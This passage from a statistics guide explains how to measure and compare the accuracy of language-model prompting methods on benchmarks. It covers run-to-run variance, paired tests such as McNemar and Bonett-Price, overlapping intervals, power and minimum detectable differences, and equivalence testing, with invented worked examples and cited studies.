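Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was much smaller on RACE-H, so an author has to compute the correction rather than guess it from the type of benchmark. Repeated answers to one question are also a group, and the clustered formula gives almost the same result for them as averaging each question's answers first.

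### How much scores vary between runs

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran their nine models 20 times each on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME and the 40 questions of the 2023 AMC, an American competition. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Answer noise alone can't explain a figure as high as 15, because if answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation on 30 questions is at most 9.1 points, and it reaches that only if the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. Their detailed results for a larger set of models are more plausible, with standard deviations of mostly 3 to 7 points on AIME and 3 to 6 on AMC over ten runs, and below 2 on MATH-500 over three runs. They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks as small as AIME.

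*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores of 64 separate runs for each of four models. On the 2024 AIME, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored between 20.0% and 43.3%, and one with 7 billion scored between 36.7% and 70.0%. The smaller model's best run beat the larger model's worst, although the models averaged 31.2% and 54.4%.

The smaller model's 64 scores have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, which is its answer noise. At an accuracy of 31.2%, one run on 30 questions has a total standard error of 8.5 points. Subtracting the variance of the answer noise from the total variance leaves question noise of about 6 points. Averaging all 64 runs removes nearly all the answer noise but none of the question noise, so the standard error for a claim about other AIME questions is still about 6 points.

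The runs also have to be independent. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and reusing one tends to reproduce the same answers. Zhu and colleagues ran each model 16 times with each of 16 fixed seeds. For the two smaller models, each seed's average stopped changing after one or two runs. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model's averages on AIME ranged from 18.3% to 36.7% depending on the seed, so the other 14 runs added nothing.

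Newer measurements fit the same pattern. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one setup on 95 tasks that require software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, though some of the variation came from the AI judge that graded the results. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model family, gives standard deviations below 1 point over three runs for almost 90% of its results. The exceptions tended to be small benchmarks, such as two with 100 and 180 questions. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averages 32 answers per question, and its scores on the 2024 AIME varied by only 0.7 to 1.2 points between repetitions. Dividing 5 or 6 points by √32 gives about the same spread, and this precision applies only to those 30 questions.

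Hardware can also affect a score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found that AIME scores differed by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Two prompting methods should therefore run on the same hardware and software.

### Which noise dominates in a comparison

Zhou and colleagues found that question noise had about three times the variance of answer noise. Wang analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that answer noise was usually larger. The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues measured noise in single scores, while Wang measured noise in the difference between two models' scores on the same questions.

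Question noise partly cancels in such a difference, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Answer noise does not cancel, because the two models' random choices are independent. In the extreme case, two methods have the same probability of success on each question. If those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each method's score has a question variance of 1/12 and an answer variance of 1/6. The difference between the two scores has a question variance of zero and an answer variance of 1/3.

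On MATH-500, Wang found that the standard error from question noise was typically less than half of that from answer noise. It was about a sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on 500 software-engineering tasks. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, answer noise also dominated at a temperature of 0.8, but question noise dominated at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

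Wang compared models, not prompting methods, but the result should often carry over at ordinary temperatures because two methods that use the same model probably do badly on many of the same questions. Repeated answers would then improve a comparison more than they improve either score alone. The benefit would be smaller for a method that reliably improves answers to one type of question and worsens answers to another, because its advantage would depend heavily on which questions the benchmark includes.

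### The wording of the prompt

Many different prompts could implement the same prompting method. The critique step in critique-and-revise could tell the model to look for mistakes, to check every calculation or to act as a strict examiner. A team that tests one wording has drawn one prompt from the many it could have written. If its claim is about critique-and-revise in general, the choice of wording is another source of variation. With N questions, V wordings and K answers for each combination, the variance of the average score is roughly:

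question variance / N + wording variance / V + question-by-wording variance / (N × V) + answer variance / (N × V × K)

The third term covers wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. The second term does not shrink as the benchmark grows, so wording matters relatively more on large benchmarks. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across wordings. For a method with 64% accuracy, tested with one wording, this variation raises the standard error from 6.8 to 6.9 points on 50 questions, but from 0.7 to 1.2 points on 5,000.

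Reasonable changes of wording often have small effects. Messing tested four wordings on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. When Zhu and colleagues moved the instruction from after the question to before it, the AIME scores of 20 models changed by at most 3 points. Changes that interfere with the answer format can have much larger effects. A fifth wording in Messing's test left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this wording, but counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

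Messing also reports that the usual standard errors are 53% to 70% too small in two applications, so the corrected ones are about two to three times as large. (An earlier version gave 40% to 60%, the range that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites.) One application was a safety benchmark on which three AI judges rated 141 model responses. Messing varied the judge, the wording of its instructions and the temperature, repeated the ratings, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each factor contributed to the variance. The choice of judge and its interactions with the other factors accounted for 73% of the variance, and wording by itself for less than 0.5%. The standard error figures therefore mainly concern AI judges and should not be applied to benchmarks with an answer key.

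A team that can run a benchmark several times should use a different wording for each run instead of repeating the same prompt, since this averages out both wording and answer noise without adding runs. In Messing's MMLU test, once every available question was in use, spreading further calls over more wordings reduced the error to about half that of a single wording at the largest numbers of calls. Both methods in a comparison should get the same number of wordings, and the team should report the average over them instead of the best. Several wordings of a question still count as one question. Kaplan, who uses six paraphrases of each question to test models for harmful tendencies, treats the question as the independent unit.

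## Comparing two methods on the same questions, and what overlapping intervals mean

In the invented example, the Wilson interval runs from 64.8% to 87.2% for critique-and-revise and from 50.1% to 75.9% for the single chain of thought. The overlap between these intervals doesn't establish that the methods are tied. Comparing the methods requires an interval for the 14-point difference. Its width depends on how often the two methods get the same questions right, which can't be determined from the separate intervals.

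### Why overlap does not show a tie

Suppose two methods' scores have the same standard error, s. Each 95% interval extends 1.96s to either side of the score, so the intervals overlap unless the scores are at least 3.92s apart.

Requiring that the two intervals not overlap is too strict, because chance rarely pushes one score far up and the other far down. If the methods answered different questions and each score has standard error s, the variances of the scores add, and the standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²), or 1.41s. The 95% interval on the difference then excludes zero once the gap exceeds 1.96 × 1.41s, or 2.77s. Statisticians call such a difference significant at the 5% level, because two equally accurate methods would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time.

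If the methods answered the same questions, question noise partly cancels in the difference. Miller gives the formula:

standard error of the difference = √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two methods' scores across questions. It is 1 if they always succeed and fail on the same questions, and 0 if their successes are unrelated. If both standard errors are s and r is 0.5, the formula gives s, so a gap of 1.96s is enough.

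| Correlation (equal standard errors) | Gap needed for significance at 5% | Chance that separate 95% intervals fail to overlap when the methods are equally accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77s | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 2.40s | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 1.96s | 0.009% |
| 0.75 | 1.39s | under 0.0001% |

Two separate 95% intervals that do not overlap are strong evidence that the methods differ, much stronger than the usual 5% standard requires. Overlapping intervals are not enough to tell whether the methods differ.

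Even on large benchmarks, two models' separate intervals can overlap when the interval on their difference excludes zero. Miller's two fictional models score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics problems. Their separate intervals, roughly 64.2% to 66.8% and 61.7% to 64.3%, overlap slightly. With a correlation of 0.50, the interval on the 2.5-point difference runs from +1.2 to +3.8 points, which excludes zero.

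### The 83% interval

One remedy is to draw narrower intervals that just touch when the difference is just significant. For two independent scores with the same standard error s, each interval should extend 1.39s (half of 2.77s) to either side. An interval of that width has 83% coverage, so some researchers plot 83% intervals and let readers judge significance by whether they overlap.

The figure of 83% is right only for independent scores. The right level is 77% at a correlation of 0.25, 67% at 0.5, and 51% at 0.75. These levels are also right only when the two standard errors are similar. If one is three times the other, as can happen when one method is close to 100% accuracy, the right level for independent scores is 88%. A chart of several methods has a different correlation for each pair, so no single level suits every comparison. Readers may also mistake the bars for 95% intervals and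 think each accuracy is more certain than it is.

In the invented example, the 83% intervals still overlap, at about 70% to 86% and 55% to 73%. This suggests no significant difference between the methods, but whether that is correct depends on how each method did on the individual questions.

### The paired standard error

A paired comparison uses the difference between two methods' results on each question. For critique-and-revise and the single chain, the difference is +1 if only critique-and-revise is right, −1 if only the single chain is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Questions with a difference of +1 or −1 are called discordant.

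Many different patterns of answers produce scores of 39 and 32 out of 50. Here are two of them:

| Number of questions (invented data) | 8-to-1 split | 15-to-8 split |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods right | 31 | 24 |
| Only critique-and-revise right | 8 | 15 |
| Only the single chain right | 1 | 8 |
| Both methods wrong | 10 | 3 |
| Correlation between the methods | 0.61 | −0.10 |

Let b be the number of questions that only critique-and-revise gets right, and c the number that only the single chain gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/N, which is 7/50 or 14 points for both splits. Its standard error is:

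√[ (b + c − (b − c)²/N) / (N(N − 1)) ]

The paired standard error is √(8.02/2,450), or 5.7 points, for the 8-to-1 split and √(22.02/2,450), or 9.5 points, for the 15-to-8 split. The formula for independent scores gives 9.0 points for both, so pairing reduces the standard error considerably for the first split but not for the second.

The split can depend on whether critique-and-revise starts from the single chain's answers or from new drafts. If it starts from the single chain's answers, the results differ only where the revision corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. With new drafts, some questions become discordant through random variation in the answers alone. A correlation slightly below zero, as in the 15-to-8 split, would still be unusual for two methods that use the same model.

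### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the discordant questions, which are those that exactly one of the two methods answers correctly. If the methods have the same true accuracy, a discordant question is equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. The test calculates the probability that fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

If the two methods are equally accurate, the 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of winners on nine discordant questions are equally likely. In nine of these sequences critique-and-revise wins exactly eight questions, and in one it wins all nine, so it wins at least eight with probability 10/512, or 0.0195. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.039, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the methods are equally accurate. This is below 0.05, so the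 difference is significant at the 5% level. With 23 discordant questions, critique-and-revise wins at least 15 with probability 0.105, so the p-value is 0.21. The difference between the same two scores is therefore significant with one split and far from significant with the other. SciPy's `binomtest(8, 9)` and `binomtest(15, 23)` give these exact p-values.

The exact test is conservative because the counts are whole numbers, so only certain p-values are possible. With nine discordant questions, an 8-to-1 split has a p-value of 0.039 and a 7-to-2 split has one of 0.18, with no possible value between them. A test at the 5% level therefore produces a false positive only 3.9% of the time. With five discordant questions, no split is significant at that level, because even 5 to 0 has a p-value of 0.0625.

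The mid-p version is less conservative because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. For 8 to 1, it adds half of 9/512 to 1/512 and doubles the total, which gives 0.021. For 15 to 8, it gives 0.15. But the mid-p test doesn't guarantee that false positives stay at or below 5%. With five discordant questions, it counts a 5-to-0 split as significant, at 0.031, although fair coins produce a split this uneven, in either direction, 6.25% of the time.

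Arawjo compared the two versions on simulated benchmarks with up to 100 questions. When the methods were equally accurate, the exact test gave a false positive in 1.0% of cases on average and the mid-p test in 1.9%. When there was a real difference, the exact test detected it in 28% of cases and the mid-p test in 33%. The mid-p test's highest false-positive rate in any setting was 7.7%. Part of the excess over 5% may be noise, because each setting had only 300 simulations. Even the exact test, whose true rate can't exceed 5%, reached 5.3%. Arawjo recommends the mid-p test, which is reasonable for most comparisons of prompting methods. The exact test is better when a false positive would have serious consequences.

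For a 7-to-1 split, the exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039, so the choice of test can determine whether a difference is significant at the 0.05 level. A team should therefore choose its test before it sees the results.

### The Bonett-Price interval

A p-value does not show how large the difference might be, so an author should also give a confidence interval. The simplest is the difference plus or minus 1.96 paired standard errors, but it has the same weakness as the Wald interval for a single accuracy. If two methods get exactly the same questions right, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero.

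Douglas Bonett and Robert Price published a simple correction in 2012. It adds one imaginary discordant question in each direction, and so two questions in total:

- b′ = (b + 1)/(N + 2)
- c′ = (c + 1)/(N + 2)
- interval = (b′ − c′) ± 1.96 × √[ (b′ + c′ − (b′ − c′)²) / (N + 2) ]

For the 8-to-1 split, b′ is 9/52 and c′ is 2/52, so the centre is 7/52, or 13.5 points. The standard error is √(0.1934/52), or 6.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from +1.5 to +25.4 points. For the 15-to-8 split, b′ is 16/52 and c′ is 9/52. The centre is the same, but the standard error is 9.4 points and the interval runs from −5.0 to +31.9 points.

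Both intervals match McNemar's test on which split is significant. Even with the 8-to-1 split, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from under 2 points to 25. With no discordant questions, the Bonett-Price interval on 50 questions would be ±5.3 points instead of ±0.

McNemar's test and the Bonett-Price interval both need one right-or-wrong result per method for each question. If a method answered each question several times, you can average its results for each question, subtract one method's averages from the other's, and apply the standard error for averaged scores to these differences. If the questions come in groups, Miller applies the clustered formula to the differences.

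### Bonett-Price or a Bayesian model

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model for paired right-or-wrong data, in which the unknowns are the two true accuracies and the correlation between the methods. Their program draws 10,000 combinations of these unknowns from a distribution of plausible values, then weights each combination by how probable it makes the observed results. The interval contains the middle 95% of the weighted differences in accuracy. The same weighted draws give the probability that one method has the higher true accuracy.

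They tested the model on simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions. Its coverage was close to the intended level, while the usual paired interval and the bootstrap fell well short when there were few questions. But as in their test of the Beta interval, the simulated data came from the distributions the model assumes.

Arawjo tested the same Bayesian method against the Bonett-Price interval on simulated benchmarks with 15 to 100 questions. Some were deliberately extreme, with nearly all the discordant questions favouring one prompting method.

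| 95% interval on the difference | Average coverage | Worst coverage in any setting | False positives | Real differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 1.2% | 20.4% |
| Bayesian, paired | 97.4% | 89.0% | 2.3% | 24.4% |
| Bayesian, ignoring the pairing | 99.0% | 90.7% | 0.7% | 14.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 25.6% |

Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price because it has better worst-case coverage, produces fewer false positives and is faster. However, the Bayesian interval detected somewhat more real differences. With 300 simulations per setting, coverage near 90% has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the 2.7-point difference between the two methods' worst settings could be mostly noise. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, the two methods scored almost the same on a combined measure of width and coverage.

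Choosing between Bonett-Price and the paired Bayesian method therefore matters much less than avoiding the bootstrap and using the pairing. Bowyer and colleagues call the version that ignores the pairing a reasonable and easier alternative, but in Arawjo's test it detected only 14.6% of the real differences. Bonett-Price is the more practical default because it takes one line of arithmetic and gives everyone the same answer. Arawjo reports that the paired Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 questions. A likely reason is that few of its 10,000 random combinations fit the data when there are many questions. The paired Bayesian method is still useful to a team that wants to state the probability that one prompting method is better.

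### When the interval includes zero

The opposite error is to call a method best because its score is higher, without checking the interval on the difference. Miller says the industry practice is to print the highest score in bold, often without a significance test. According to a survey that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

In Miller's fictional example, the model that loses on the 5,000 mathematics problems wins on two other benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points. The 95% intervals for those two differences run from −1.0 to +7.2 points and from −0.7 to +6.1, so chance could explain both. Counting wins would favor this model, even though only its loss in mathematics is statistically significant.

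It would be easy to make the same error with critique-and-revise, which got 39 questions right, and the majority vote, which got 38. Suppose that only critique-and-revise was right on five questions and only the vote was right on four. The exact p-value is then 1.0, and the Bonett-Price interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −10.6 to +14.4 points, so this evidence does not show that critique-and-revise is the best method.

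Calling the two methods equally good would also be wrong. The data are compatible with both a 10-point loss and a 14-point gain, and either would matter to a user. To show that two methods are practically equal, a team first has to choose the largest difference it would ignore, say 3 points. The whole interval on the difference then has to lie between −3 and +3.

### A bolding rule based on overlap

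*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares systems in which one model answers alone with systems in which several copies of it work together, under equal limits on reasoning tokens. Instead of bolding only the top score, the paper's main table more carefully bolds the most accurate system and every other system whose 95% bootstrap interval overlaps that system's interval.

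This rule guards against declaring a winner on a very small difference. But it treats overlap as a tie, and the paper describes the single model as the best or "statistically indistinguishable from the best" at all but the lowest limit. Bold type shows only that two separately computed intervals overlap. A paired test could still find a clear difference between two bold systems.

Tran and Kiela also publish the counts needed for a paired test of two of their systems on 1,175 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several linked facts. One is a single model, and the other passes its work through a sequence of steps. Both are limited to 1,000 reasoning tokens.

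| Model | Only the single model right | Only the sequence right | Difference in accuracy | Bonett-Price interval | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 124 | 72 | 4.4 points | +2.1 to +6.7 | 0.0003 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 96 | 60 | 3.1 points | +1.0 to +5.1 | 0.005 |

With Gemini, the Wilson intervals for the two systems are 30.5% to 35.8% and 26.2% to 31.3%. These overlap, so both systems would be in bold in a table of just these two with Wilson intervals, even though the paired evidence for a difference is strong.

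The absence of bold type is weaker evidence here than it would normally be that a system is less accurate than the leader. Non-overlap is a strict test, but the published intervals look too narrow. The interval for the single Qwen model runs from 26.0% to 27.1%, a width of 1.1 points, while a Wilson interval for that score on 1,175 questions is about 5 points wide. In a few cases, the published interval excludes the accuracy it belongs to. For example, the Qwen sequence at a limit of 500 tokens scored 22.6% but has an interval from 22.9% to 23.5%. An ordinary bootstrap over the questions would not produce such intervals. A system could therefore lose its bold type because of a gap well within the noise from sampling the questions.

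### When only the totals are available

Many papers publish only each method's accuracy and the number of questions. A reader can still calculate an interval on the difference as if the methods had answered different questions. For scores of 39 and 32 out of 50, the interval is 14 ± 17.6 points, or −3.6 to +31.6. Miller notes that this works even if the two scores come from different random subsets of a benchmark. If the methods answered the same questions and their scores are positively correlated, the interval is wider than necessary. It is then good evidence of a difference if it excludes zero, but the methods may still differ if it doesn't.

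Bowyer and colleagues mention a better interval for small samples, Newcombe's hybrid score interval, but consider it harder to implement. In fact it only requires the two Wilson intervals. If method A has accuracy p_A and Wilson limits l_A and u_A, and method B has the corresponding values, the limits are:

- lower limit = (p_A − p_B) − √[ (p_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p_B)² ]
- upper limit = (p_A − p_B) + √[ (u_A − p_A)² + (p_B − l_B)² ]

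In the example, this gives an interval of −3.8 to +30.7 points. Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend drawing random values from each method's Beta distribution and subtracting them. If every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, that gives nearly the same interval and a probability of about 94% that critique-and-revise is better.

A reader willing to assume a typical correlation can get a narrower interval. Wang found that on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. If the two models have equal standard errors, this implies a correlation of 0.5. Wang applies this to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for which Meta's Llama 3 report gives intervals of about ±7 points. Without pairing, two models would need to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be significant,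 but with Wang's approximation they would need to differ by only about 7.

In the invented example, assuming a correlation of 0.5 would give an interval of +1.5 to +26.5 points, which excludes zero, while assuming no correlation gives an interval that includes zero. Two prompting methods on one model may also be more similar, or less similar, than the models Wang compared. An interval based on the rule estimates what a paired analysis would probably show, and an author who uses one should say so.

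The totals do limit the possible paired results. Critique-and-revise got 11 questions wrong, so there are at most 11 questions that only the single chain got right. The number of discordant questions is therefore between 7 (split 7 to 0, exact p = 0.016) and 29 (split 18 to 11, exact p = 0.26). For the p-value to be below 0.05, there can be at most one question that only the single chain got right, or two with the mid-p version.

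A reader who needs a firmer answer has to ask the authors for the question-level results, or at least for the two discordant counts. Those counts and the total number of questions are enough to calculate McNemar's test and the Bonett-Price interval without rerunning the model.

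## How large a difference a small benchmark can detect

Suppose critique-and-revise really is 14 points more accurate than the single chain, and on 20% of questions exactly one of the two methods is right. A team that compares them on 50 questions with the exact McNemar test has only about a 51% chance of a significant result. This probability is the design's power, the chance of a significant result when there is a true difference of a given size. Researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a design can detect with 80% power. A team can estimate it before running the comparison.

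### The sample-size formula

A difference is significant at the 5% level when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is δ, the observed differences from repeated samples form a bell curve centred on δ, and about 80% of that curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below δ. For 80% power, that point has to be at the significance threshold, so δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

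Miller writes the standard error of a paired difference as √(V/N), where N is the number of questions and V is the variance that each question contributes:

V = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B

Here ω² is the question noise in the difference, σ_A² and σ_B² are the two methods' answer noise, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. Setting δ to 2.80 × √(V/N) and solving for N gives the sample-size formula:

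N = 7.85 × V / δ²

The factor 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before 2.80 was rounded. The number of questions needed grows in proportion to the noise, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions.

In Miller's first example, ω² is 1/9 and there is no answer noise, because each question's score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Detecting a 3-point difference takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Comparing prompting methods that each give one right-or-wrong answer per question takes more. With answer noise of 1/6 for each method, as in Miller's second example, V is 4/9 and the comparison takes almost 3,900 questions.

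The second example has 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. With one answer per question from each method, the minimum detectable difference is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question from each, V falls from 0.444 to 0.144, which lowers the minimum detectable difference to 7.5 points. Even unlimited answers would only lower it to 6.6 points, because more answers don't reduce the question noise.

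Both examples use ω² = 1/9, which Miller derives from success probabilities that are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between the methods. That correlation gives ω² = 1/12 instead. With this value, the first example requires 727 questions, and the smallest detectable differences in the second are 12.9 and 6.8 points.

Some authors estimate the smallest detectable difference by multiplying the standard error by 1.96 instead of 2.80, but a design would detect a true difference of that size only half the time. Mirzaei reports a median standard error of 2.6 points for comparisons on 150 questions and says the design can identify differences of roughly five to six points. With 80% power, the smallest detectable difference is typically 7.3 points.

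### Right-or-wrong answers

When each method answers every question once, V is d − δ², where d is the share of discordant questions. Since δ² is usually small, the minimum detectable difference is approximately:

δ = 2.80 × √(d/N)

| Questions | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 40% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (16 points) | (23 points) | 32 points |
| 50 | (13 points) | 18 points | 25 points |
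| 198 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points | 12.6 points |
| 500 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points | 7.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |

The figures in parentheses are impossible, because a difference in accuracy can't be larger than the share of discordant questions. In those cases no true difference gives 80% power. With 30 questions and 20% discordant, the largest possible difference is 20 points, which occurs when every discordant question favours the same method. The exact McNemar test needs at least six discordant questions to reach significance, and there would be that many only 57% of the time. The approximation works well for 50 questions and 20% discordant, where the exact test has 81% power to detect a difference of 17.7 points.

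Doubling the discordance rate raises the detectable difference by 41%. In the invented example, 18% of questions are discordant in the 8-to-1 split and 46% in the 15-to-8 split, so 50 questions could detect a difference of about 17 points in the first case and 27 in the second.

A team that doesn't know the discordance rate can estimate it as about p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. This estimate follows from Wang's rule of thumb for paired standard errors and gives about 20% at 72% accuracy and 9% at 90%. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, found a similar rate when comparing two ways to choose which video frames a model sees. The two methods were discordant on 37 of 200 questions (18.5%), which gives a minimum detectable difference of 8.5 points.

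A pilot run gives a better estimate of the rate of discordant questions for the methods being compared, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a margin to the resulting sample size. The pilot is much less useful for estimating the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn that effects estimated from small preliminary samples are often far too large, especially when they look interesting enough to justify a follow-up. Calculating the required number of questions for several plausible differences is safer. If 20% of questions are discordant, detecting a difference of 14 points takes about 80 questions, 5 points about 630, and 3 points about 1,750.

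Software that does this calculation may assume a different design. The `power` function in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free Python library, uses a formula for unpaired scores by default. For accuracies of 64% and 78%, such a formula gives a sample size of about 160 questions per method, twice as many as the paired design needs at 20% discordance. The library also has a simulation option that allows for correlation between the methods.

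Averaging several answers to each question also makes smaller differences detectable on real benchmarks. On HumanEval's 164 questions, Wang puts the standard error of the difference between two typical models at 4 points with one answer per question and at 1 to 2 points with averaging. Multiplying these standard errors by 2.80 gives detectable differences of about 11 points with one answer and 3 to 6 points with averaging.

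### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A non-significant result is compatible with every difference inside the confidence interval. When Mirzaei had a 7-billion-parameter model pick the best of eight solutions to GSM8K questions, its choices were 2.0 points less accurate than a majority vote over the same solutions, with an interval from −5.3 to +0.7. Mirzaei describes the two methods as performing equally well at this model size, but the interval includes a 5-point loss, which would matter to many users.

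*Memory Canonicalization* (2026) handles a similar result more carefully. It reports a difference of 0.009 on its own scale for 172 paired cases and estimates that the design could detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. It concludes that the data cannot distinguish an effect too small to detect from no effect, and that detecting an effect of the observed size would take 10 to 15 times as many cases.

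A power calculation should use the standard error and a difference chosen independently of the observed result. Some researchers instead compute power as if the observed difference were the true one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) advises against this because the result is only a transformation of the p-value. For example, a difference with a p-value of 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%.

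### Equivalence and non-inferiority

An equivalence test is the formal way to show that a difference is smaller than the largest one a team would ignore, called the margin. It consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against the possibility that the new method is worse by at least the margin and one against the possibility that it is better by at least that much. Both are significant when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. (The level is 90% because each test leaves out 5% on one side. Requiring the 95% interval to fit is stricter.)

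Lin used this procedure on a set of 900 questions about long videos. A more elaborate way of choosing frames was 1.2 points more accurate than using evenly spaced frames, with a 90% confidence interval for the difference of −1.2 to +3.7. The test therefore shows that the two methods are equivalent within 5 points but not within 3. Lin chose 5 points because papers on frame selection report gains of up to that size, so the test rules out a gain that large but not a smaller one.

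A non-inferiority test needs only one of the two one-sided tests. It suits the claim that users would lose at most a certain amount of accuracy by switching to a cheaper or simpler method. The team in the invented example may want to show that the majority vote is less than 5 points worse than critique-and-revise. With five discordant questions favouring critique-and-revise and four favouring the vote, the 90% Bonett-Price interval for critique-and-revise's advantage runs from −8.6 to +12.4 points. The team can't make the claim, because the vote could be 12 points worse.

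The team must fix the margin before it sees the results, because otherwise it could always pick one just wide enough to contain the confidence interval. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects AI judges, states that it set its threshold for a negligible effect after the first judge's results were in. It also warns that a small estimate from an underpowered comparison is not evidence of a small effect.

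Fifty questions are almost never enough to show equivalence. With 20% discordant questions, the 90% interval extends about 10 points to either side of the observed difference, so even two methods with identical scores would fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. With no discordant questions, the 90% Bonett-Price interval narrows to ±4.5 points, which is still too wide for a 3-point margin.

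For two methods that really are equally accurate, with 20% discordant questions, an 80% chance of passing takes the following numbers of questions:

| Margin | Equivalence | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | about 1,900 | about 1,370 |
| 5 points | about 690 | about 490 |

### Why significant results from weak designs overstate the effect

When a benchmark has low power, an observed difference usually has to be much larger than the true difference to reach significance. With 50 questions, the smallest significant difference under the exact McNemar test is 12 points, which occurs when there are six discordant questions and all of them favor the same method. If the true advantage is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by a factor of at least 2.4. With that advantage and 20% discordant questions, the test is significant about 7% of the time, and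 the average significant difference is about 17 points.

Gelman and Carlin define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it becomes a problem below about 50% power. Below about 10% power, there is also a considerable risk that a significant result has the wrong sign. In one of their examples, a survey of 2,972 people, the percentage of children who were girls was 8 points higher for attractive parents than for other parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on sex ratios suggests a true difference of well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, significant estimates from such a survey would be about eight times too large on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign. A benchmark with thousands of questions can also be too small if the true difference is small enough.

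Card and colleagues brought this argument to language processing in 2020. For a test set of 500 questions, a true improvement of 2 points and 10% discordant questions, they estimated a power of 25% and an exaggeration ratio of 1.9. With 2,000 questions, the power rose to nearly 80% and the ratio fell to 1.1. They also examined GLUE, then a popular collection of language-understanding tests. On its smallest test, which had 147 questions, they estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 5.3 points for 80% power. Papers that claimed a new record on that test reported an average gain of 1.7 points. Across the collection, they estimated that 46% of 57 claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power.

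Lin shows the same instability with real results. In 35.8% of 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the 900, the difference between the two ways of choosing frames had the opposite sign to the difference on the full set. The difference within the subset was significant in only 2.8% of the subsets.

Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, prefers teaching critical effect sizes, such as the 12 points above, to teaching exaggeration ratios, and calls the idea of a sign error conceptually incoherent. Gelman replied that the ratios are still useful for planning studies and for understanding what happens when researchers select significant results. They disagree about how best to measure and explain the inflation, but both accept that it occurs.

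### When a small benchmark is enough

Large effects can be detected with few questions. PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 18 points with 40 chains per question. By the formula, about 75 questions would have been enough to detect that gain, even if 30% of them were discordant. On 150 MATH-500 problems, Mirzaei found that letting a 3-billion-parameter model choose among eight solutions was 17.3 points less accurate than taking a majority vote over them. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −24.0 to −11.3 points, so more questions would hardly change the conclusion.

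Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, since the chance of success beforehand was close to zero. But a benchmark of such problems usually gives no information, because the model fails them all. Once models solve some of the problems, comparisons between models have the usual noise.

A significant result on a small benchmark is also valid evidence of a difference, since a test at the 5% level produces false positives at most 5% of the time when the methods don't differ, however few questions there are. The Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* disputes the common belief that significant results from low-power tests are very likely to be flukes. The likelihood depends on what share of the tested methods really work. If half do, false positives make up about 6% of significant results at 80% power and a third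 at 10% power.

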